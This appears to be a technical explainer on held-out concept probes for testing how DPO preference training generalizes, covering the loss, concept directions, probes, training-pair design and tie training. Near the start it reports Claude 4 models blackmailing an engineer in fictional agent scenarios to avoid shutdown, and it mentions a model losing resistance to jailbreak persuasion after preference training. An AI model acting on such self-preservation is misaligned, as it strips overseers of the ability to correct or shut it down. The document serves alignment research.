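# Held-out concept probes for testing how preference training generalizes

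## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

A held-out concept probe tests how preference training generalizes in a language model. Researchers train the model to prefer certain responses on some instances of a concept, such as admitting one's own mistakes, and then test it on instances that look different but that the model represents as alike. They want to know whether the training attached the behavior to surface cues in the training text or to a concept the model already had, though training may also have changed the concept.

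A chat assistant multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418. The right answer is 408, and the user is about to use the result in a longer calculation. The assistant can point out the error or continue with 418. A developer collects a few thousand exchanges like this, marks admitting the error as the better response in each, and trains the model on them. The trained model now admits arithmetic errors in chat. The developer then uses it as an agent, which carries out a task of many steps by itself, running commands and writing a log. One step, a file backup, fails without stopping the run. Does the model write in the log that the backup failed?

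If the model reports the failed backup, the training may have affected a behavior as general as reporting one's own errors. But the model might have reported the failure before any training, and even a real change could depend on a word like "error" that appears in both settings. If the model doesn't report the failure, the training may have tied the new behavior to features of arithmetic chats. The model may also never have had a concept covering both a multiplication error and a failed backup, through which the behavior could spread. The yes-or-no result shows little unless the experimenter also knows how the model behaved before training, how similarly it represents the two situations, and what the training changed in those representations.

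Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with its Claude 4 models. Most of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. When the models acted as agents in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had been enough for chat but not for agents. Yet other chat data, which also looked unlike agent work, did transfer well. The same researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on a small set of chats in which the assistant advises a user about an ethical dilemma, and the rate of misconduct in the agent scenarios fell from 22% to nearly zero. They trained the model to imitate good responses and did not use preference pairs.

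### Preference training and the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A model that has only been trained on large amounts of text can produce many kinds of response, good and bad, and preference training shifts probability among them. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$.

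The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to score responses as people would, then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do both at once. Their method, DPO, starts from the assumption that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of choice. The model $\pi$ that earns the most reward while paying a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has a known form:

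$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too expensive to work out. It depends on the prompt alone, however, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the probabilities of two models, the frozen copy and the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. Let $\Delta_w$ be the logarithm of the chosen response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its logarithm under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $\Delta_l$ be the same quantity for the rejected response. The loss is then

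$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

The log ratio $\Delta_w$ is positive when the model in training makes the chosen response more likely than the frozen copy does, and negative when the model makes it less likely. The log ratio $\Delta_l$ does the same for the rejected response. Training widens the margin $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$. The factor $\beta$ sets how much a given departure from the frozen copy counts, so with a small $\beta$ the model has to move further to lower the loss by the same amount. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all training pairs. In each update, pairs that the model still orders wrongly count more than pairs it already orders correctly. The loss limits drift only through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, without a separate term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

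The loss can fall during training even as the preferred response becomes less likely and remains less probable than the rejected one. Suppose the frozen copy gives the admission of a mistake a log probability of −40 and the silent continuation −30, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Both log ratios start at zero, and the loss is about 0.69. Training then moves the two log probabilities to −42 and −38. The log ratios are now −2 and −8, so the margin is 6 and the loss is about 0.44. The admission is less likely than before, and silence is still more likely than the admission. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) discusses the general problem that DPO rewards an advantage relative to the reference model, and some solutions satisfy that objective while contradicting the preferences in the data. An experimenter therefore has to confirm that behavior changed on cases like the training ones before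 asking how far the change spread.

The loss has no term for any particular concept, so anything that helps the model favor chosen responses over rejected ones will lower it. In the arithmetic pairs, the chosen responses may share features besides honesty, such as an apology, extra length, or the word "actually". *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that if the concepts are statistically independent, the reward splits into a sum of scores, one per concept, and some of those scores belong to properties that merely correlate with the preference labels. The paper reports such a side effect in a model that became worse at resisting attempts to talk it out of its safeguards after preference training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset.

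### Activations, concept directions and linear probes

To see which of these properties a model has picked up, researchers look at its internal state. Text passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in a small model such as Qwen 2.5-7B. At each layer the model computes a vector for every token, a list of a few thousand numbers, and this vector is the activation. One can compare two activations $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity,

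$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The lengths of the vectors play no part in it.

Much work on model internals assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. This is known as the linear representation hypothesis. To find the direction, researchers usually collect texts that express the concept and contrasting texts that do not, average the activations of each set, and subtract one average from the other. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference in means as a widely used estimate that gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position, from which researchers select.

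When the concept is a trait of the model's own responses, the resulting vector is called a persona vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used a typical method to find one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers ran altruistic and non-altruistic responses through the model and averaged the activations over all tokens of each response. A second model rated every response for altruism from 0 to 100, and they kept only pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the non-altruistic one scored below 50. The persona vector is the mean difference in activations between the two responses over those pairs. They worked mostly at layer 20, where the vector's effects were stable. For the arithmetic case, the two sets would be responses that admit an error and responses that don't mention it.

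A linear probe uses classification to find the same kind of information. Researchers label a set of activations by hand or with another model, then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ predicts the label from the activation $h$. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and the fit relies on whatever best separates the two sets, so a probe fitted to a few hundred examples can detect topic or length instead of the intended concept. A difference in means has the same weakness if the two sets of texts differ in topic. High accuracy also shows only that the property is readable from the activations. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes (activation steering) and check whether the output changes.

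### Output patching and concept shaping

One account, output patching, holds that preference training ties new outputs to surface cues in the training prompts. The model learns to admit an error when the prompt includes digits, an equals sign and a user waiting for a number. The rival account, concept shaping, holds that training works through the model's concepts, and it has two versions. In the first, training links the behavior to an existing concept. The model already had a direction that separates its own errors from its successes, and after training that direction leads to an admission. In the second, training changes the concept, either by turning the direction or by altering which cases lie along it. For example, the model might come to represent a failed backup as one of its own errors rather than as a routine system event.

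*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) is an early study of the inside of a DPO-trained model. It used DPO to make GPT-2, a small early language model, less toxic. After training, the weight vectors it had identified as promoting toxic text were still in place and could still elicit toxicity. Every parameter of the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, and many tiny shifts together steered the output away from toxic text. This is evidence against a large change in the concept, at least for that model and that behavior. The result is consistent with output patching, but also with linking, because a model that keeps its concept of toxicity and changes only what follows from it could show the same nearly unchanged weights.

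*The Value Axis* (2026) hints at what linking might look like. The paper studies a direction that encodes whether the model is on the right track, and it used DPO to train 50 models to pick one preferred word each. Accuracy at picking that word rose from 27% to 88%. In a sample of ten of the models, the preferred word ranked highest on the axis in 24.1% of the assistant's responses before training and 35.9% after, where chance is 25%. In the user's prompt, the rate barely changed, from 19.3% to 20.2%. Training thus seems to have connected the word to an existing direction when the model answers, without changing how the model reads the word in a question. The rise on the axis is much smaller than the rise in accuracy, so the axis is unlikely to account for all of the new behavior.

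A shift in a model's activations after preference training is easy to overinterpret. *MetaSteer* (2026) shows that, for a choice between two fixed next tokens, the log probability gap that DPO widens is a linear function of the model's last activation. The quickest way to widen the gap is to push that activation along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. We should therefore expect some shift along some direction after any preference training, including training that only patched outputs. An experimenter has to show that the shift follows a direction found independently, from texts outside the training set, and that it appears on cases the training didn't cover.

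### Why more of the same prompts cannot decide

The standard check on a trained model is to set aside a random tenth of the prompts before training and test the model on those. This is close to useless for telling which rule the model learned, because every prompt set aside is another arithmetic chat, with the model's own error appearing alongside the digits, the phrasing and the waiting user. A model that learned "admit errors" and a model that learned "apologize when a sum appears in chat" will both score near 100%. Testing on ten times as many such prompts would make the score more precise but give no further evidence about which rule the model learned.

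Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models fine-tuned on identical data can generalize differently. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning on chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy leaned toward cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. A test on a few more cheeses would hardly have distinguished them. Because the difference came from what each copy had learned before fine-tuning, a held-out concept probe examines the model's concepts before training as well as after.

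Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model in public use. It was trained on synthetic dilemmas close in structure to Anthropic's own blackmail test, and its measured blackmail rate fell to near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

The remedy is to test models on cases where the concept and the cue predict different answers. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this with examples in the prompt. A value and a shallow feature predicted a user's choices equally well in those examples, and the test then broke the pairing. Across nine models, the answers followed the value only 30% of the time. The experiment changed no weights, so it is direct evidence of how models infer preferences from examples, but only indirect evidence of what they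 learn from training.

Choosing test cases that look different to a person is still not enough, because the model may represent them similarly. A chat about arithmetic and an agent's log look different, yet the model's activations may be nearly the same for a wrong product in one and a failed backup in the other. The activations may also differ widely between two chats that a person would consider similar. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of four base models on one value at a time, 49 values in all, and recorded how each training run shifted behavior on a list of 66 values. They then compared how well different measures of similarity between two values predicted the effect of training on one value on behavior related to the other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted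 this effect, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best measures based on activations reached 0.45, against a ceiling of 0.89 for any measure that treats the two values symmetrically.

The 0.05 is a stand-in for human judgment, because a sentence-embedding model compared the descriptions. The correlation rose substantially when the same embedding model compared examples of behavior instead, so part of the gap is between describing a value and showing it in action. The 0.45 also leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even so, an experimenter who picks "distant" cases by topic alone has little reason to think they are distant for the model. If a case is distant in the activations too, a failure to transfer is not evidence for or against output patching, because transfer would not be expected under concept shaping either.

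### The dispute over capability gains

Developers cannot check every situation a model will meet, so they need it to behave well for the right reasons, as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues. Researchers have long disagreed about whether trained dispositions will survive a large gain in capability. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that by default they will not, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking but nothing comparable pulls a system's objectives toward those of its trainers. On this view, a leap in ability will reveal the system's good conduct as shallow. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that reality corrects errors of skill, since code built on a wrong logarithm fails, but does not correct a slightly wrong value in the same way. Beren Millidge's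 essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes the opposite position, arguing that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about and noting that reward models are often far smaller than the models they help to train. Recent results give this side some support. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an ordinary run, and the model beat an equally trained baseline on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved conduct in other fields. These results show that good conduct can spread across fields at a given level of ability, however, while Soares's prediction concerns what happens when ability jumps. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of the dispute,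 Steven Byrnes traces the disagreement to whether the system is robustly motivated to be, for example, obedient, which the optimists' argument assumes. A held-out concept probe can examine a small part of that assumption, for one behavior in one current model.

### The steps of the test

1. Write the training pairs so that the concept and a surface cue both fit the preference. Sort all cases into case families, groups that share topic, format and wording style, and keep whole families out of training. Agent logs would be one such family.

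2. Before any training, run a wide range of cases through the model, record the activations and find out which cases it groups with the training cases. A failed backup belongs in the test of transfer only if the model places it near the admitted arithmetic slips.

3. Give each held-out case two distances from the training data. Surface distance covers words, format and topic, and model distance comes from the activations of the untrained model. The most useful members of the probe set, the held-out cases used for testing, are far away on the surface and close by in the model.

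4. Train the model by DPO. Train another copy on the same prompts and responses with the preference labels randomized. This sham training shows how much changes merely because the model has seen the material again.

5. Compare the behavior of the untrained model and both trained copies on the probe set. The transfer score is the share of the possible change in behavior that the training achieved there, so a model that already reported most failed backups earns no credit for continuing to do so.

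6. Measure what moved inside the model. Compare the concept direction before and after training, and check whether any shift also shows up on held-out cases and exceeds the shift under sham training.

7. Read the behavior and the internal measures together. Transfer that fades with surface distance favors output patching, transfer that follows model distance favors concept shaping, and the internal measures help to tell a new link from a changed concept.

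## Building training pairs that fit both a concept and a surface cue

In a held-out concept probe, the concept and the surface cue must predict the chosen response equally well in the training pairs and predict different responses only in the probe set. If some training pairs reward the concept where the cue is missing, the model can learn from them to distinguish the two, and the probe no longer shows which rule the model would have learned without those pairs.

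### Choosing the concept

The model has to recognize the concept before preference training starts. A model that can't tell a failed backup from a successful one won't report the failure, however much it has learned about admitting mistakes. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a simple check of this kind for grammar. They fine-tuned each model to classify sentences by one feature, with no competing cue, and set aside the results for any feature the model couldn't learn this way. An experimenter with preference pairs can instead fit a linear probe to the model's activations before preference training, and must also confirm that the model groups the held-out cases with the training cases.

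The cue should be about as easy to detect as the concept. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on how easily the feature can be decoded from the model after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a similar result for images, where models given two equally predictive features typically favored the one easier to decode at the start. If the cue is the single word "error" and the concept takes three sentences of context to recognize, the model may favor the cue only because it is easier to detect.

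A suitable concept also appears in many formats, because the experimenter has to keep whole case families out of training. For example, admitting one's own mistakes can come up in a chat, an agent's log, a code review or a letter to a customer. Correct citation style would be a poor choice because it rarely applies outside documents with references.

Finally, the model must be able to express both the concept and its opposite. Each pair needs a rejected response that lacks the concept but is otherwise as good, such as a fluent continuation that ignores the wrong product. The model must also be able to produce the chosen response. Bhalla and colleagues note that preference training can hardly teach a concept that the model almost never expresses beforehand, at least without harming other abilities. Before planting traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in a preference dataset, they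 rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in the earlier supervised fine-tuning data, because the model lacked some of the traits.

### Leaving two readings open

A cue can appear in the prompt or in the responses. In the arithmetic pairs, the digits and the equals sign are in the prompt. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the digits alone favor neither response, but training can still teach the model to admit an error whenever digits appear. An apology appears only in the chosen response, so training can reward it directly.

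Suppose every training prompt contains both digits and a mistake by the model. The pairs then fit the rule "admit your mistakes" and the rule "in arithmetic chats, say you made a mistake", but they also fit "always say you made a mistake". To exclude this last rule, the experimenter adds pairs with neither the concept nor the cue. In one of these, the model has correctly said who wrote a novel. The chosen response continues the conversation, and the rejected one apologizes for a mistake that never happened.

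### The four kinds of test case

The probe set covers every combination of the concept and the cue, which gives four kinds of case. The table shows how a model would behave on each kind under five rules. All the rules except the last fit the training pairs just described.

| Rule the model learned | Wrong product in a chat (concept and cue) | Failed backup in a log (concept only) | Correct product in a chat (cue only) | Successful backup in a log (neither) |
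|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit any mistake | admits | admits | no admission | no admission |
| Admit a mistake in any arithmetic chat | admits | no admission | admits falsely | no admission |
| Admit mistakes, but only in arithmetic chats | admits | no admission | no admission | no admission |
| Admit if there is a mistake or any arithmetic | admits | admits | admits falsely | no admission |
| Always admit a mistake | admits | admits | admits falsely | admits falsely |

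New wrong products in chats show whether the training worked at all. If the model doesn't admit these mistakes, its failure to admit a failed backup isn't evidence about generalization. Failed backups test whether the behavior depends on the cue, and if the model admits one, it isn't following either of the rules limited to arithmetic chats. Correct products test whether the cue alone is enough to trigger an admission. Successful backups detect a general drift toward apology, which would look like transfer if the experimenter tested only failed backups. Actual models will make admissions at rates somewhere between never and always.

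A failed backup lacks the digits found in the training cases, and it also appears in a new format, a log. The model may not mention the failure simply because it writes logs in a fixed style. A fifth kind of case, a wrong product inside an agent's log, helps test this because it has both the concept and the digits in the new format. If the model doesn't mention this mistake either, the missing digits can't be the whole reason it didn't mention the failed backup.

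### A precedent from linguistics

Warstadt and colleagues used the same layout in the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, a collection of 20 classification tasks. Each task pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" somewhere before "a", while every negative sentence has neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two features and comes from a different set of templates. Other sentences from the new templates keep the training pairing, to check whether the model can classify sentences from those templates. The score runs from 1, for a model that always follows the grammatical feature, to −1, for one that always follows the surface feature.

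The researchers tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, an early language model. They pretrained 12 themselves, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the other was the public version, trained on about 30 billion. Most versions passed nearly all the single-feature checks, so they represented the grammar. But on the ambiguous tasks, only the public version favored grammar with any consistency, and even it often followed the surface cue. *Mini Minds* (2023) later found a similar gap in two small models on 11 of the tasks. Most scores were above 0.9 with unambiguous training data, and scores were lower with ambiguous data. Finding a concept direction before preference training therefore does not guarantee that training will use it.

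Very few counterexamples were enough to change the outcome. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule between 0.1% and 0.3%, and on one task the public version needed only 10 examples in 10,000. These were small models learning to classify sentences, so the thresholds may not hold for DPO. Still, an experimenter with 3,000 preference pairs should search them for the few in which the concept appears without the cue. Deliberately adding such pairs in increasing numbers would measure how strongly a model is biased toward the cue.

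The choice of cue also mattered, as the RoBERTa models rarely relied on sentence length but strongly favored capitalization over grammar. Results from a single cue may therefore reflect that cue more than the concept, so it is worth training separate copies of the model with different cues.

### Cues in the responses: the Deep Value Benchmark

When the cue is in the responses, the test has to offer a choice between one response with only the concept and another with only the cue. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark this way, using examples in a prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) had earlier set the intended label of standard language tasks against distractors such as passage length, and the Deep Value Benchmark applies the idea to moral values.

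The 11 values include duties, such as justice and avoiding harm, and broader values such as tradition. The shallow features are stylistic, such as formal or informal address. A prompt might show a user who always picks an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The test question then pairs an agent that avoids harm but speaks informally with one that promotes justice but speaks formally, and the model predicts which the user will choose. The researchers drew 400 such pairings across eight fields, including health care, law and finance. For each pairing, they gave the model 5, 20 or 40 examples and asked ten test questions, each in a separate prompt.

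The models followed the value 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and all nine scored below chance. This suggests they had learned a pattern from the examples, mostly the style. Adding examples made no difference, with rates of 31%, 30% and 30% for the three prompt lengths. Telling the models to generalize the deeper value raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The choice of value had a larger effect, with the rate reaching 51% for tradition.

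This may not all be error, because with a perfect pairing, either prediction is consistent with what the user did. In the researchers' checks of the materials, participants who knew the user's value picked the matching option in 91% of trials, and in a second check participants matched options to their descriptions with 98% accuracy. But these participants didn't have to infer the value from ambiguous choices, so neither figure is a human score comparable to 0.30. The models tested, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

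Most importantly, the models learned only from examples in a prompt and predicted somebody else's choices, so the 30% can't be used to predict what a model itself will do after DPO. The design can still be used for DPO, including the human checks and the balancing, which puts each value on the preferred side in some trials and on the other side in the rest. Balancing in weight training requires two copies of the model. One trains on pairs in which the admission is formal and the silent continuation is informal, and the other trains on pairs with the styles swapped. If both copies choose the admission when it is no longer paired with the style it had in training, a general preference for formal prose can't explain the result.

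### Imbalances in length, tone and format

Preference pairs usually contain unplanned cues, such as the extra length of an admission. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection used to train reward models. When only one response had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

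Small imbalances like these may be enough to teach a strong habit. To measure this habit, the researchers made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Across the five features, the feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, and people chose it about half the time. Structure was less of a problem, because people liked the lists too. These results don't show what DPO would do with the same data, but DPO fits the same kind of comparison as a reward model.

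When a language model rewrites a response to add jargon, it also makes other changes, such as smoothing the grammar. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the new version again to remove the jargon, and compared the two rewrites. An experimenter can produce admissions and silent continuations for a probe in the same way, then match them for length.

Extra training pairs can overcorrect an imbalance. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features the models had not relied on too heavily before fine-tuning.

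Which model wrote a response can also be a cue. Some developers take every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from a weaker one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared this with drawing responses from a pool of models and having a judge pick the better one. DPO models' accuracy in ranking the training pairs differed by about 27% between the two methods, which the paper takes as a sign that using a single pair of generators adds systematic signals beyond the intended preference. Having one model write both responses is safer.

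### Auditing the pairs before training

An experimenter can list likely cues by hand but will miss some. Bhalla and colleagues search for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a refusal or a table. One version of their audit works as follows:

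1. Run both responses of every pair through the model and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, since a single behavior often spreads over several of them.
3. Sort the pairs into clusters by topic, without regard to which response was chosen.
4. For each pair $i$ and feature group $m$, compute a score $u_{i,m}$. It is positive if the group's features appear more in the chosen response and negative if they appear more in the rejected one.
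5. For each cluster $B_k$, subtract the average score outside the cluster from the average inside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

6. Split the data in half and keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves.

The researchers tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on the Dolci dataset with DPO and measuring which features became more or less common in its responses. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes. Predictions from a second version of the audit, designed to find effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. The clusters this version finds often make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

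The subtraction in step 5 removes whatever holds across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer everywhere. In a probe's training set, built around one concept and one cue, both run through nearly all the pairs, so the subtraction could hide what the experimenter wants to see. The plain averages of $u_{i,m}$, or a comparison with an ordinary preference dataset, are more informative here. The audit should find the concept and the planned cue, and any other large difference is a reason to rewrite the pairs. Finding no other large difference doesn't prove that there is none, since the dictionary may lack a feature for some cue. The features can also be hard to separate in training. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to use less of one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually declined as well.

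### Weakening a cue with ties

Some cues survive every rewrite. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain how DPO comes to rely on them and offer a remedy. They assume a simplified model with fixed features, in which training changes only the weight on each feature. Take one concept feature and one cue feature, and let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be their values in the chosen response minus their values in the rejected one. Write $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ for the averages of these differences, and $S_{cc}$, $S_{ss}$ and $S_{cs}$ for the averages of $d_c^2$, $d_s^2$ and $d_c d_s$. As long as the margins stay small, DPO settles where the weight on the cue has changed by

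$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{S_{cc}\,\mu_s - S_{cs}\,\mu_c}{S_{cc}\,S_{ss} - S_{cs}^2}$$

The cue can gain weight if chosen responses have more of it on average, which makes $\mu_s$ nonzero. It can also gain weight when $\mu_s$ is zero, if it rises and falls with the concept from pair to pair. In that case $S_{cs}$ is nonzero, and part of the concept's weight leaks into the cue. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses therefore isn't enough. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style between responses but notes that this leakage remains. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

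In a perfectly ambiguous training set, $d_s$ is a fixed multiple of $d_c$ in every pair. The numerator and denominator of the fraction are then both zero, and infinitely many ways of dividing the weight between concept and cue fit the data equally well. The division the model ends up with depends on how it represented the two features before training and on how the training algorithm updates it. The probe is meant to measure this division.

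The remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the cue, and randomly labels one response in each pair as chosen. In the arithmetic case, a tie could be two admissions of the same mistake, one with an apology and one without. Because each label is equally likely, the expected loss on a tie with margin $m$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)]$, which is lowest when $m$ is zero. Training on ties therefore reduces any preference for the apology. It doesn't reduce the preference for the concept, which is the same in both responses and so contributes nothing to the margin.

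Moya and colleagues tried this on a language model choosing the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the right answer, but in training the better hotel also tended to differ in irrelevant ways, such as the age of the building. After ordinary DPO, the model was right 92% of the time on similar data, 74% once the irrelevant details no longer predicted the answer, and 64% when they pointed to the wrong hotel. With ties added, the figures were 92%, 83% and 87%. The test is artificial because the researchers controlled the list of attributes, and they name natural preference data as the next step.

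Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that training on a tie changes nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. They make each tie by taking the chosen response from an ordinary pair and altering only its surface features, then measure the margin that a DPO-trained model assigns between the two versions. Training on the ties with the largest margins reduced reliance on the cue about as much as training on a larger random selection.

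A probe can rule out unplanned cues, such as apology or length, by using pairs whose two responses match on those cues, so that only the planned cue still competes with the concept. If the planned cue is in the responses, pairs that match on it must stay out of the main training run, because they would favor the concept over the cue. They should be used to train a separate copy of the model, which should follow the concept more often if the test can detect the difference. Matching the responses can't remove a cue in the prompt, since both responses share the prompt. Removing that cue takes pairs such as an arithmetic chat where the product is correct and the chosen response continues without an apology.

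Training on ties may also make a model worse at some tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, report that adding tied pairs to standard DPO made models worse at translation and summarization, and that versions of DPO that treat ties as a separate outcome avoided this. Tied pairs also require someone to judge that two responses are equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, a reader raised the case of a judge who can tell only how good a response looks after careful inspection, not how good it is. Ties from such a judge can reduce a model's reliance on cruder signs of quality, but not on features that still fool the judge.

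## Finding cases the model itself groups together

A model may represent a wrong product and a failed backup as the same kind of event or as two unrelated ones. The experimenter has to find out which before preference training starts, because training may change the representation. The usual method is to compute a separate concept direction for each case family and test whether the directions are interchangeable.

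### Computing a direction for each family

The procedure for persona vectors supplies most of the steps. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied it to traits such as evil and sycophancy, and Liu and colleagues applied it to values. For one family, such as agent logs, it works as follows:

1. Write one instruction that asks for the behavior, such as reporting any failed step, and another that asks for its opposite.
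2. Have the model respond to prompts from the family under each instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 prompts with five wordings of the instruction.
3. Have a second model score every response for the behavior and for coherence, and discard responses that fall short on either.
4. Take the difference in mean activations between the two sets of responses, as for the altruism vector. For family $F$ at layer $l$, with $+$ for responses that show the behavior and $-$ for the opposing ones, this is

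$$v_{F,l} = \bar{h}^{+}_{F,l} - \bar{h}^{-}_{F,l}$$

5. Add the vector to the activations at each candidate layer while the model answers new prompts, and keep the layer where this changes the behavior most. Use the same layer for every family.

Liu and colleagues tried every second layer from the tenth onward and chose layer 16 for Olmo-3-7B and layer 18 for Qwen-3-8B. The exact choice mattered little because, except at the last layer of the Qwen models, the similarities between values ranked in nearly the same order at other layers, with an average rank correlation above 0.9.

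Both sets of responses come from the same family, so the subtraction removes most of what marks a text as a log. Raw activations would work less well, because they might be similar for all logs, whatever happened in them. But the subtraction doesn't remove other differences between the two sets, such as the extra length of an admission. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided differences in wording by running the same response through the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response tokens were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

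A persona vector captures how the model responds, but the experimenter also needs a direction for the situation the model is responding to. The experimenter can find one by recording the activation at the last token before the response, for prompts that contain a mistake and for matched prompts that don't, and taking the difference between the two means. A model may represent wrong products and failed backups similarly even if it admits neither in its responses. Such a case is a good starting point for a held-out concept probe, because preference training could link the new behavior to an existing concept.

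Three tests can show whether two families share a representation. From weakest to strongest, they check whether the families' directions are similar, whether a linear probe fitted on one family works on the other, and whether steering with one family's direction changes behavior in the other.

### Similar directions

The simplest test is the cosine similarity between the two families' directions. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, so even 0.2 is far above chance. To get an upper benchmark, the experimenter can split one family's cases in half and compute a direction from each half. If the cosine between these two directions is only 0.6, sampling noise alone could explain why the cosine between families is as low as 0.5.

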